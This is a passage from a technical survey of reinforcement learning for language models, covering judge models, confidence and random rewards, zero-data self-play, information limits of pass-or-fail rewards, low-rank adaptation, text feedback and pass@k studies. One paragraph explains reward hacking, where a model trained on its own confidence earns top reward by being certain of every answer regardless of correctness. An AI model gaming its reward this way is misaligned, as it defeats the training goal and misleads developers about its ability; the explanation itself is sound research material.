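### Using a model as the judge

Developers can't use a vote to pick the best of eight letters of apology, because no two will be the same. They can instead give a judge model written criteria, like the rubrics described in the first section, which are outside information about what counts as good. Or they can use a reward model that has learned from preferences. Either kind of judge limits what the solver can learn, because once the solver's answers are all so good that the judge can't tell them apart, the rewards no longer help the solver improve.

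J-Zero, the method that Chu and colleagues propose, tries to raise this limit by training the judge too. The difficulty is to find new preference pairs without asking people and without trusting the judge's own scores. J-Zero uses two kinds of pair in which one answer ought to be better because of how the system produced it:

- For the same question, the solver's answer should beat the challenger's, because only the solver has trained to answer.
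- An answer that the solver worked out in parts, and the challenger then combined, should beat one that the solver wrote in a single attempt.

Chu and colleagues checked these assumptions by asking another model, Claude Opus 4.8, to choose between the answers. It chose the solver's answer over the challenger's in 87.9% of pairs in the first round, and in about 66% later. It chose the answers built from parts only 21.1% of the time in the first round, so most of those training pairs ranked the worse answer higher. That share rose to more than half from the fourth round on, and eventually to 70 to 80%.

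| Qwen3-4B-Base | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero with a fixed judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 |

The two versions of J-Zero performed similarly for three rounds. The one with the fixed judge then levelled off, while the full version was still improving after ten. This is good evidence that the fixed judge limited improvement in this experiment. However, the judge started as an existing reward model trained on preference data collected with human help, so the result isn't evidence that a model can supply its own standards. The policies were also base models without instruction training, so some of the improvement on open-ended tasks may come from learning to answer in the expected form.

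### Confidence, structure and random rewards

A model's own confidence is even easier to use as a reward than a vote or a judge. A confident language model might give 99% to one possible next token, while the probabilities are closer to equal if it has no idea. Wang, Li and colleagues explain that Intuitor, a method from 2025, rewards a model more the further its probabilities are from equal. A related method, EMPO, rewards a model for making its outputs less uncertain. In their comparison, EMPO reached 71.5%, again almost the same as training with the true answers.

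Confidence can be a useful signal at the start because a pretrained model tends to be more certain when it is right. Rewarding confidence during training weakens that connection. A model could earn the highest reward by being completely certain of every answer, right or wrong. This is a simple case of reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without reaching the goal.

The best result in the comparison, 72.2%, came from a reward that doesn't depend on the answer. SARL, the team's own method, groups the steps of a solution by similarity, draws a network of how the solution moves between the groups, and rewards networks that are tightly clustered and have short paths. Wang, Li and colleagues take this as evidence that good reasoning has a recognisable structure. But if rewards based on votes, confidence, structure and true answers all give nearly the same improvement, most of it may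 not come from the information in the reward.

#### Rewards from a coin toss

In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues found that some models improved at mathematics even when trained with random rewards or rewards for wrong answers. The effect was strong in Qwen models and often absent in other families. The improvement from random rewards is puzzling because if the reward is unrelated to the answer, the average policy gradient update is zero, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average update.

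Researchers have offered several explanations for why random rewards can improve some models' mathematics. Shao and colleagues suggested that the cause is GRPO's limit on how far a token's probability may move. With a 20% limit, a token with a probability of 0.01 is no longer reinforced once it rises above 0.012. A token with a probability of 0.9 has an upper limit of 1.08, and since no probability can exceed 1, the limit never stops it from rising. Random updates might therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do, which in some models is sound mathematics. Others argued that the limit doesn't explain the effect, and that accurate models produce fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce. Still others suspected that the test problems had been in the training text.

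Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested these ideas on OLMo-2, an open model with published checkpoints from throughout its training. They used newly generated arithmetic problems, so the model couldn't have memorised them. They ran 500 steps of RL from each checkpoint, with either correct or random rewards.

| OLMo-2 checkpoint | Average gain with correct rewards | Average gain with random rewards |
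|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining (34 billion tokens) | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
| End of pretraining (3,896 billion tokens) | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |
| 5 billion tokens into the next stage | Large | 26.8 points |

The next stage, mid-training, uses a smaller selection of high-quality, task-focused text. Across twelve checkpoints from this stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and the gain exceeded 10 points at only three. Results also varied widely between runs at the checkpoint with the largest average gain, where accuracy started at 13.5% and four of the eight runs reached between 59% and 77.5%. A developer couldn't rely on random rewards as a training method.

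Two further experiments help locate the cause. In one, the team trained the last two checkpoints in the table on the same answers with the same random rewards. The later checkpoint gained more in both comparisons, 4.5 points against 0.6 and 13.7 against 2.9. Both checkpoints had the same number of wrong answers rewarded, so that number can't explain the difference. In the other, the team replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still told the model to solve a mathematics problem and show its reasoning, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without that instruction, no run exceeded 23%.

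Mao and colleagues conclude that the model already has abilities it doesn't use reliably, and that almost any training in the right context can sometimes bring them out. They allow that the effect may be superficial, such as learning a more reliable way to write answers. The outside information comes from the pretraining text and the instruction in the prompt, not from the reward.

The finding makes many self-training results harder to interpret, because most of the experiments in this section used Qwen models. An improvement over the starting model doesn't show that the model learned anything from a vote or a judge. Comparisons between rewards on the same model are more informative. In SPADE, the 30-billion-weight model gained only 1.2 points when trained on a fixed set of environments it had written beforehand, against 8.1 with the full method. The general effect of RL can't explain that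 difference. The four nearly equal scores in the SARL comparison provide little evidence about which reward is best.

### Starting from nothing

Every method so far starts with a model trained on a large part of what people have written. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) removes that human text too. It starts with two small networks, a generator and a learner, both with random weights. The generator writes programs, a simple machine runs them, and the learner tries to predict each byte of their output from the bytes before it. A byte is a number from 0 to 255, and computers store text, images and sound as sequences of bytes, so a learner trained only on program outputs can be tested on any of these.

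The programming language has eight basic instructions and ten shortcuts for common combinations. It can express any computation, given enough time and memory, and every string of instructions runs without an error. Some programs print 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on, but most do nothing interesting.

#### Rewarding progress instead of difficulty

The generator needs a reward for useful programs, but there is no outside verifier to judge which programs are useful. Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding programs whose output was hard to predict. But the language has an instruction that reads random bytes, and a program that prints them produces output that is as hard to predict as possible and contains nothing to learn. The output would stay just as hard to predict however long the learner trained on it, so the generator would keep earning the full reward. The proposer in *Absolute Zero* avoids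 this problem because an unsolvable task earns nothing, but this setup has no pass rate that could be used to detect an unlearnable sequence.

Instead, the reward estimates whether a program fits with what the learner has recently been learning. Let θ stand for the learner's weights now and θ′ for its weights halfway through training so far. For a program with output y, the reward is

r = |∇L(y; θ) · P(θ′ − θ)|,

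where L is the learner's prediction error on y, ∇L shows how the error changes with each weight, and P rescales each weight's contribution in the same way as the learner's training algorithm does. The dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. Apart from the rescaling, this is an estimate of how much the error on y would change if the learner's recent changes were undone.

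Suppose the learner has only two weights. Since the halfway point, the first has risen by 2 and the second hasn't changed, so θ′ − θ is (−2, 0). If a program's output has the gradient (−0.5, 0.1), its reward, leaving out P, is (−0.5) × (−2) + 0.1 × 0 = 1. The learner still makes mistakes on this output and can reduce them by continuing to change its weights in the same direction. A program that prints random bytes might have a much larger gradient, say (0, 3), but its reward is 0 because nothing the learner has recently learned helps predict those bytes. If the learner already predicts a program's output perfectly, the gradient is about zero, and so is the reward.

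The team chose this formula after trying several at small scale. They measured error in bits per byte, where lower is better and giving all 256 byte values equal probability scores 8. On web text, a learner with a million weights scored 5.34 with this reward and 7.75 when it trained on random programs. When the team rewarded programs for the opposite, the learner scored 10.62, worse than guessing uniformly. When they shuffled the rewards among the programs in each batch, it scored 5.96 on text, keeping about three quarters of the improvement over random programs. On images it kept only a little over a third. So the adaptive reward helps, but on text much of the benefit came from other parts of the method.

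The generator wrote programs for geometric sequences by round 256 and for Fibonacci-like sequences by round 512. The team found neither kind in 164 million programs drawn at random.

#### Improving on data it never trained on

Cowsik and colleagues then tested whether more self-play made the learner better at predicting real data. For each kind of data they fitted the curve

L(C) = E + A C^(−b),

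where C is the computing power used, E is the error that would remain however much was used, and A and b are constants. A larger b means that the error falls faster towards E. For web text, b was 0.123, so ten times as much computing power removes about a quarter of the remaining gap.

| Data | b from self-play | b from training on that kind of data |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.123 | 0.048–0.099 |
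| Small photographs | 0.145 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Speech (8-bit) | 0.260 | 0.12–0.14 |
| Formal mathematics | 0.129 | 0.17 |
| Program code in C | 0.116 | 0.17 |
| Human DNA | 0.435 | 0.01–0.06 |

The exponent b describes only how fast the error approaches its limit E, and E is higher for a learner that has never been trained on the data. The comparison therefore doesn't mean that self-play teaches more about text than text does. Programs can teach copying, counting, repetition and nesting, which occur in almost any kind of data, but not facts about the world, such as that Paris is in France. The researchers say that such facts "must ultimately enter through interaction with that world".

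The learner also picked up some ability to infer a rule from examples. After seeing enough examples, it could reverse a string or look up an entry in a new dictionary with almost 100% accuracy, although it had never trained on these tasks. Learners trained on random programs showed little sign of this ability.

Self-play also gave ordinary training a useful start. A model trained first by self-play needed 320 million tokens of recorded sound to finish training, while one that started from random weights needed 496 million. The two differed much less in final quality, and the comparison doesn't count the computing power already used for self-play.

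The team used some natural data to choose settings such as the learning rate and batch size, because the self-play loop itself gives no good way to choose them. They picked the settings that gave the lowest error on web text and DNA. The learner never trained on either, but its results on those two aren't fully independent of the data, which may have affected the unusually high exponent on DNA. The results on images, sound and music are cleaner evidence of transfer, since none of that data influenced the settings.

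The models had fewer than 25 million weights, thousands of times fewer than DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and nobody has shown that the same trends continue in larger models. People also designed the programming language, the networks and the reward. This method relies less on human data than the others in this section, but it is also the furthest from producing a usable system.

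## How much can be learned from one success or failure?

A text of ten thousand tokens gives a model ten thousand tokens to predict, while an attempt of the same length may end in a single pass or fail. Information theory measures this difference in bits. The result of a fair coin toss carries one bit. An outcome with probability p carries −log₂(p) bits, so less likely outcomes carry more.

### Labels and verdicts in bits

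Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a question a probability of p. A label that reveals the answer then carries −log₂(p) bits. If the model makes its own attempt instead, it passes with probability p and fails with probability 1 − p. A pass carries −log₂(p) bits, a failure carries −log₂(1 − p), and the average is

H(p) = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

| Probability of the correct answer | Bits from a label | Average bits from a pass or fail |
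|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 0.00001 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |

At p = 0.01, a pass would be very informative, but 99 attempts in 100 fail, and each failure only rules out an answer that was probably wrong anyway. The last row describes an untrained model that picks its next token at random from 100,000 possibilities. It would need about 100,000 guesses to find the right token from right-or-wrong verdicts, while a single label identifies it.

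If a question has a single right answer, a label carries at least as much information on average as a verdict, because anyone who knows the answer can mark the attempt. The formulas appear to show the opposite when p is above 0.5. At p = 0.9, for example, they give 0.15 bits for a label and 0.47 for a verdict. But the label figure is the surprise of one particular answer, while the verdict figure is an average over passes and failures.

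### Dividing by the length of the attempt

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord adds a second factor, the number of tokens a model must write before it receives a success or failure signal. In pretraining, every token is a label. A token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 can carry around 16 bits at first, but the next token becomes more predictable as the model learns, and Ord puts the figure at about 3 bits for most of pretraining. As a rough check, he assumes that GPT-4 has about 10¹² weights, which can hold about 3 × 10¹³ bits, and that it was trained on about 10¹³ tokens. Dividing the bits by the tokens again gives about 3 bits per token.

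For RL, Ord starts from DeepSeek-R1, which used about 12,000 tokens per problem on the AIME in its first version and about 23,000 in a version from May 2025. Training on solutions of that length gives less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. Agents need even more tokens. To reach a 50% success rate on software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, OpenAI's o3 was allowed some 16 million tokens per task, though it may not have needed most of them. Ord guesses that a million tokens of output would be typical, which gives less than 1 bit per million tokens. He concludes that the move from pretraining to RL reduces the information available per hour of computing by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

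The effects of a low success rate and long attempts multiply. A model that solves 1% of its problems and writes 10,000 tokens per attempt gets 0.08 bits of information from each attempt, or 0.000008 bits per token.

Ord gives several reasons to treat these numbers with caution. They are upper limits, and a model may learn much less than the limit from either kind of training. Much of the information in internet text is nearly worthless, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment, while success or failure at a task always matters for that task. Trainers may also find ways to get more than one bit from an attempt. Ord still expects a gap this large to have practical effects, and suspects that it will affect how wide a range of things models learn. The next section discusses this conjecture.

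### Why a pass rate near one half helps

H(p) is largest at p = 0.5, where the verdict is hardest to predict. This is another reason self-play works so well. A program playing against a copy of itself wins about half its games, so each result carries close to one bit. A curriculum that makes mathematics problems harder as the model improves has the same effect. The pass rate doesn't have to be exactly 50%, because the curve is fairly flat in the middle, and any rate between 20% and 80% gives at least 0.72 bits per attempt.

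Outside that range, the information per attempt falls quickly, and a model that starts far below it needs a lot of training to reach it. Suppose that each tenfold rise in the pass rate takes about the same amount of computing power, roughly as the scaling curves of pretraining suggest. Going from one success in 100,000 attempts to one in 10 then takes four equal steps. During the first three, each verdict provides at most 0.08 bits. Labels provide the most information when the pass rate is this low, so it makes sense to use pretraining and worked examples until the model succeeds fairly often, and then switch to rewards.

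Outcomes also provide little information when an agent nearly always succeeds. Ord points out that many practical uses need success rates above 99%. At 99%, each outcome again provides only 0.08 bits on average, and most of that comes from the rare failures. Making a good agent dependable may therefore take many more attempts than making a mediocre one good.

### A few bits about the right thing

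RL often improves a strong language model within tens to thousands of updates, far faster than bits per token alone would suggest. In *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on multiple-choice chemistry questions, and its accuracy on new questions rose from 41.3% to 68.9% in 200 updates. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's whole run took 10,400 updates.

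The most likely explanation is that the few bits in a reward all concern what the training is for. A worked solution also contains the writer's variable names, phrasing and order of presentation, and supervised training tries to reproduce all of it because nothing marks which parts made the solution correct. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) describes how RL separates the useful information from the rest. With k attempts at a problem and a pass-or-fail reward, the useful information is at most k bits, and everything else in the attempts is random variation. Features that lead to success are consistently correlated with the reward, while other features match it only by chance, so their effects cancel out over many new attempts as those of the useful features add up.

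This also explains why a model can't get around the limit by training on the text of its own correct solutions. Each solution may be thousands of tokens long, but the model wrote it, so the only outside information is the verifier's choice of which solutions to keep.

A large difference in ability can come with only a small amount of information about the correct answers. Mao and colleagues prove that choosing one of N finished training runs adds at most log₂(N) bits of this information, or three bits for eight runs. In their experiments with random rewards, accuracy varied so widely between eight runs from the same checkpoint that three bits were enough to pick one with far above average accuracy.

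Go shows even more clearly that a limit on information doesn't fix how much ability a system gains. The rules fit on a page, and perfect play follows from them, so in the information-theoretic sense a player who knows the rules already has all the information needed to play perfectly. The player would still need an enormous calculation to work out the best moves. AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games supplied at most 4.9 million bits in wins and losses, and the rest of its skill came from computation, mainly tree search with the rules. Conversely, a list of a million random digits holds 3.3 million bits, but a model that memorised it would be no better at anything else.

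Getting so few bits from each outcome still matters when a system has a lot to learn. No one could teach English to an untrained network by telling it whether each page it wrote was acceptable, because it would never write an acceptable page. Language models avoid this problem because they have already learned most of what the task requires during pretraining.

### How small can the change be?

If rewards supply so little information, a model shouldn't need billions of adjustable weights to absorb it. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) tests this prediction with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W, the model uses

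W′ = W + γBA,

where γ is a fixed number and B and A are narrow matrices. The rank is the number of columns in B and of rows in A. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full training adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, and LoRA at rank 1 adjusts 8,192.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems with a method close to GRPO. They chose a Llama model because Qwen models had already been pretrained on data that improves their mathematics, which makes it harder to see what RL adds. Even at rank 1, LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full training. In a larger experiment with Qwen3-8B on harder problems, LoRA at several ranks and full training had almost identical learning curves. With both methods, solutions grew longer as the models learned to check their work and backtrack. In supervised training, however, LoRA at low ranks fell behind full training once the dataset held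 more than it could store.

Thinking Machines also give a proof of the limit. A REINFORCE update is

G = S × Adv, with S = ∇log π(y|x),

where y is the attempt and Adv its advantage. S has one entry per weight, but it depends only on the current policy and the text it happened to write. The advantage is the only part that depends on the reward function, so

I(G; R) ≤ H(Adv).

I(G; R) is the information that the update G carries about the reward function R, given the training so far, and H(Adv) is the average information in the advantage. The formula doesn't include the size of the model. An update may change billions of weights, but the advantage, a single number, sets how far they move and in which of two opposite directions.

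In the Llama run on the MATH problems, about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each gave at most 320,000 bits. The rank-1 matrices contain 3 million adjustable numbers, almost ten times as many, so LoRA would have had enough capacity even if each attempt had taught the model several bits. At one bit per attempt, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts supplied around 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes, to a model with 671 billion weights. Thinking Machines predict that LoRA could reproduce that result too.

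Morris and colleagues tested how small the addition could be and still work. Their method, TinyLoRA, builds the change to each matrix from fixed components, some taken from the original weights and some random, and trains only how much of each to use. If all the matrices share these settings, the whole change can be set by a handful of numbers. Training just 13 numbers (26 bytes) raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 76% to 91%.

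| Numbers trained | Accuracy after RL | Accuracy after supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Training made three passes over 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each problem on each pass. The rewards for those 90,000 attempts carried at most 90,000 bits of information, of which the model could store at most 208 bits.

Much of the 15-point gain may come from adapting to the prompt and the required form of the answer. In the set-up used for harder problems, the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before training and 91.8% with 13 trained numbers. But there were real gains on the harder problems too. The average over six mathematics benchmarks was 40.3% before training, 50.1% with 13 trained numbers, 53.2% with 196 and 55.2% with all 7.6 billion.

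Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only had to change its style, for instance by writing longer solutions. Two of their other findings fit this explanation. Larger models needed fewer trained numbers to get close to their best performance, and Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models, which may have seen similar problems in pretraining. All the experiments were in mathematics, and training a model in a subject where it lacks knowledge might require far larger changes.

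### Getting more from each attempt

The one-bit limit applies to a policy gradient with a single pass-or-fail reward. Thinking Machines notes that other kinds of RL could learn much more from an episode, for example by training the system to predict what it will observe, somewhat as MuZero learned to predict rewards. Language model developers have mostly tried to make the feedback more informative.

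The simplest change is to give partial credit, so that a program that passes seven tests out of ten earns 0.7 instead of 0. A scale with ten levels carries up to log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits. A reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it. Process rewards raise the limit further, since separate verdicts on 50 steps can carry up to 50 bits if the judge is reliable.

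#### Written criticism

In *LLM-as-a-Coach*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) calculate that a written comment of 1,024 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 150,000, can carry up to 17,600 bits, over 5,000 times as much as a score from 1 to 10. They warn that this is a theoretical maximum and doesn't measure how much a model can use, because language is repetitive and a comment may be wrong or irrelevant.

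One experiment directly compared training on scores with training on written advice, using open-ended requests. In the first method, a judge model scored each response. In the second, the same judge wrote general advice based on the response, such as to support claims with concrete details. A copy of the model was then given this advice in its prompt, and training moved the original model's token probabilities towards the copy's. After training, the model no longer needs the advice in its prompt.

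| Model, acting as its own judge | Benchmark | Before training | Trained on scores | Trained on advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | AlpacaEval | 34.5 | 37.3 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | WildBench | 17.6 | 18.4 | 21.8 |
| OLMo-3-7B | AlpacaEval | 43.6 | 45.9 | 50.8 |
| OLMo-3-7B | WildBench | 39.0 | 42.1 | 47.5 |

In these four comparisons, the gain from advice was between two and five times the gain from scores, which is worthwhile but far less than a factor of 5,000. But when GPT-4o acted as the judge for Qwen3-8B, the version trained on scores did slightly better on AlpacaEval, 38.2 against 37.4.

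*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger gains on logic puzzles. During training, the model answers a question, reads a critique and tries again. It won't have a critique when people use it, so training has to use the second attempts to improve its first answers. The first method makes the model more likely to give its successful second answers on the first try. In the second method, the model also learns to predict the critique. On Knights and Knaves, puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth, accuracy was 5.8% before training, 37.3% after ordinary GRPO, 80.2% with the first method and 88.0% with the second. The differences were much smaller on MATH problems, where GRPO reached 52.6% and the new methods reached 54.8% and 56.7%.

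The content of the critiques mattered. When Song and colleagues replaced them with a single sentence giving only the verdict, the first method did worse. However, a model with 235 billion weights wrote the critiques for a learner with 8 billion. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the stronger model's knowledge, and a developer whose own model is already the strongest would have no stronger model to use.

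#### Error messages, and a failed replication

A program that crashes produces an error message, which costs nothing and needs no stronger model. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use such messages to assign credit to single tokens. Their method, SDPO, lets the model write a program and then puts the error message, or a correct program from the same group of attempts, into the prompt. The model doesn't write a new program at this point. The training software recalculates how probable each token of the old one is in the light of the feedback f, and the advantage of a token yₜ is

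Aₜ = log [π(yₜ | x, f, earlier tokens) / π(yₜ | x, earlier tokens)].

Suppose a program should list the numbers below n but includes n itself. If the model gives the faulty token a probability of 0.8 at first and 0.2 after the feedback is added to the prompt, the token's advantage is log(0.2/0.8), or about −1.4. Tokens that the feedback doesn't affect get an advantage near zero. GRPO would have lowered the probability of every token in the program equally.

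On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems, SDPO reached 48.8% and GRPO reached 41.2%. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. Hübotter and colleagues also averaged the token advantages into one number per program, which removes the step-level credit but keeps the influence of the error messages. This version still beat GRPO, so both the step-level credit and the error messages seemed to help.

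The training and test problems were the same, however. Only half of the tests for each problem were new. When Adhinarta and colleagues repeated the experiment with separate sets of problems, the advantage disappeared:

| Model | Change on new problems with GRPO | Change on new problems with SDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 points | −2.5 points |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 points | −0.5 points |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +2.6 points | −9.9 points |

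SDPO improved faster at first on the problems it trained on, but with both Qwen models GRPO overtook it even there after about 160 updates. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) describes a similar pattern in mathematics when solutions had to be short. SDPO's training scores rose quickly, but its accuracy on two contests levelled off below GRPO's.

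Adhinarta and colleagues measured the updates themselves, and their results suggest what went wrong. They compared each method's gradient on the training problems with the policy gradient on new problems, using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two gradients point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. For Qwen3-8B, the similarity was −0.17 with SDPO and +0.12 with GRPO. SDPO's gradients barely changed from one run to the next, while GRPO's were very noisy. SDPO's richer feedback therefore pushed this model steadily but slightly away from better performance on new problems, while GRPO's single bit pushed it towards better performance on average, despite the noise. For the two other models, SDPO's similarity was positive but lower than GRPO's.

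Richer feedback may therefore be most useful when the reward carries no information. *I-SDPO* applies SDPO's update while every attempt at a problem fails, which leaves GRPO with no gradient, and relies on rewards once some attempts succeed. It averaged 70.3% on science questions, 4.6 points above SDPO alone and 13.6 above GRPO, but the evaluation covered only one model and one set of benchmarks. On questions from the same collection, Adhinarta and colleagues found that training with SDPO on one science lowered average accuracy in the other domains they tested by 7 to 17 points, so gains within a subject are weak evidence of the effect outside it.

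Written feedback may also speed up learning without improving the final results much. Sayana, Todi and Jash (2026), in *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs*, trained a small model to write instructions for a larger one whose weights stayed fixed. When the small model could read critiques of earlier instructions as well as the scores those instructions received, training converged up to 2.4 times as fast, but the final results were only modestly better.

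## Does this training create new abilities or make existing ones reliable?

AlphaGo Zero began with random weights and became stronger than any human player, so reinforcement learning can create abilities. Its effect on a language model is harder to determine, because the base model has already learned a lot of mathematics and programming from text. Training on outcomes might teach the model to solve new problems, or might only make it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. To find out, researchers give the base model many attempts at the same problem. If it fails no matter how many times it tries, and the trained model succeeds, training has added an ability.

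### Giving the base model more attempts

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a pass@256 of about 92%. In practice, researchers sample n attempts at each problem, where n is at least k, and count the correct ones, c. They then calculate the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the n would include a correct one,

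1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The benchmark score is the average over all problems.

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k at the same time. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and after training it solves A 90% of the time and B never. Its average pass@1 rises from 11% to 45%, but its pass@256 falls from over 99% to 50%.

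Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in many models. They compared Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, and Llama-3.1-8B, with versions trained by RLVR. They allowed at least 128 attempts per problem on six mathematics benchmarks, and 1,024 on the hardest. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them once the number of attempts reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-weight base model was about 9 points ahead with 128 attempts. Programming problems and mathematics problems with pictures gave similar results.

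The team also trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it along the way:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Between training steps 150 and 450, the share of new problems the model solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose by about 3 percentage points, while the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell by more than 4. On the 2024 AIME, another trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems at least once. The base model solved the same 19 and four others.

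Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what this kind of training can achieve. They argue that this is because attempts very different from the base model's usual output are mostly nonsense and get no reward, so training pushes the model back towards what it already does. But their own data contain small exceptions. With one algorithm, Reinforce++, the trained model's pass@256 was about half a point above the base model's on all three problem sets, and a programming model solved one problem that its starting model never did.

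A small model can learn to solve more problems by training on another model's solutions. DeepSeek fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight Qwen model using solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, as labels. The fine-tuned model's pass@k was well above the base model's at every k that Yue and colleagues tested.

Smaller experiments also suggest that this training makes existing abilities reliable. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identified 29 grade-school problems that a model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved each one within 64 attempts. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) found that training on one or a few problems greatly improved a model's performance in mathematics, which is hard to explain if the model was learning new mathematics.

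### Lucky answers and short training runs

A correct final answer is weak evidence of ability if the model had hundreds of chances to guess it. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-14B-Base solved 100% of GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, at least once in 1,024 attempts per question (pass@1024), while a version trained on mathematics solved 97.5%. Each question has four options, so random guessing would reach 99% in only 16 attempts, and the base model's lead isn't evidence of greater ability.

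Luck is less likely to explain Yue and colleagues' results, because they read the solutions to problems their models rarely solved. On GSM8K, the base and trained models each had 25 problems that they solved at least once but in under 5% of attempts. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of its 25, and the trained model to 23. On the hardest AIME problems, the base model had a sound solution to five out of six, and the trained model to four out of six. A program is also very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance. Still, the result can depend on the measure, since training did widen the range of solvable problems on Wen and colleagues' stricter one.

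A more serious objection is that the training may have been too short. The run in the table above lasted 450 steps, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400. The most direct reply to Yue and colleagues is *ProRL* (2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), *ProRL* found that long training kept extending the range of problems the model could solve on some hard programming tasks and unfamiliar puzzles, but the gains levelled off on others.

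For *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. Training took about 16,000 chip-hours, roughly a sixth of what R1-Zero needed, though the model had only a fraction of a percent as many weights. Long runs tend to stall because the model's attempts become too similar for useful comparison. A penalty for drifting from a reference model helps keep the attempts varied, but it eventually blocks further learning. NVIDIA therefore replaced the reference model from time to time with a recent copy of the model in training. The average score on a single attempt (pass@1) rose by 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Single-attempt scores alone can't settle whether the model learned to solve anything new. The model had also trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions before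 this run.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, offer an explanation for why training widens the range in some experiments and narrows it in others. They built a small version of the problem using a network that recognises handwritten digits. In pretraining, the most common digit appeared about 16 times as often as the rarest. They then trained the network with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 for naming the right digit.

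- When they trained it mostly on common digits, or on all digits equally, pass@k fell.
- When they trained it mostly on rare digits, pass@k rose at first, then fell as the network forgot the common ones.
- When they started from random weights instead of the pretrained network, pass@k did not shrink.

Nguyen and colleagues found that training language models on a mixture of problems mainly improved performance on the easy ones, but that hard problems did the most to extend what a model could solve. Gains are visible in a subject the base model barely knows because it has little to forget. The base model already solves many mathematics problems, however, and losses on those can hide gains on the hard ones. This would explain both the *ProRL* results and those of Yue and colleagues.

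### Twenty steps in a row

On long tasks, pass@k can also make a gain in reliability look like a new ability. Suppose a task has 20 steps, all of which must go right, and the base model gets each step right half the time. If the steps are independent, it completes the task with probability 0.5²⁰, or about once in a million attempts. Even with 1,024 attempts, it has only a 0.1% chance of succeeding at least once. If training raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the model completes the task with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36% of the time.

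Training on the whole task couldn't have started this improvement, because a group of eight or even a thousand attempts would almost certainly have contained no success. The model first has to become more reliable on shorter tasks. Once it reaches 80% per step, it completes the 20-step task about 1.2% of the time, so attempts at the whole task can earn rewards.

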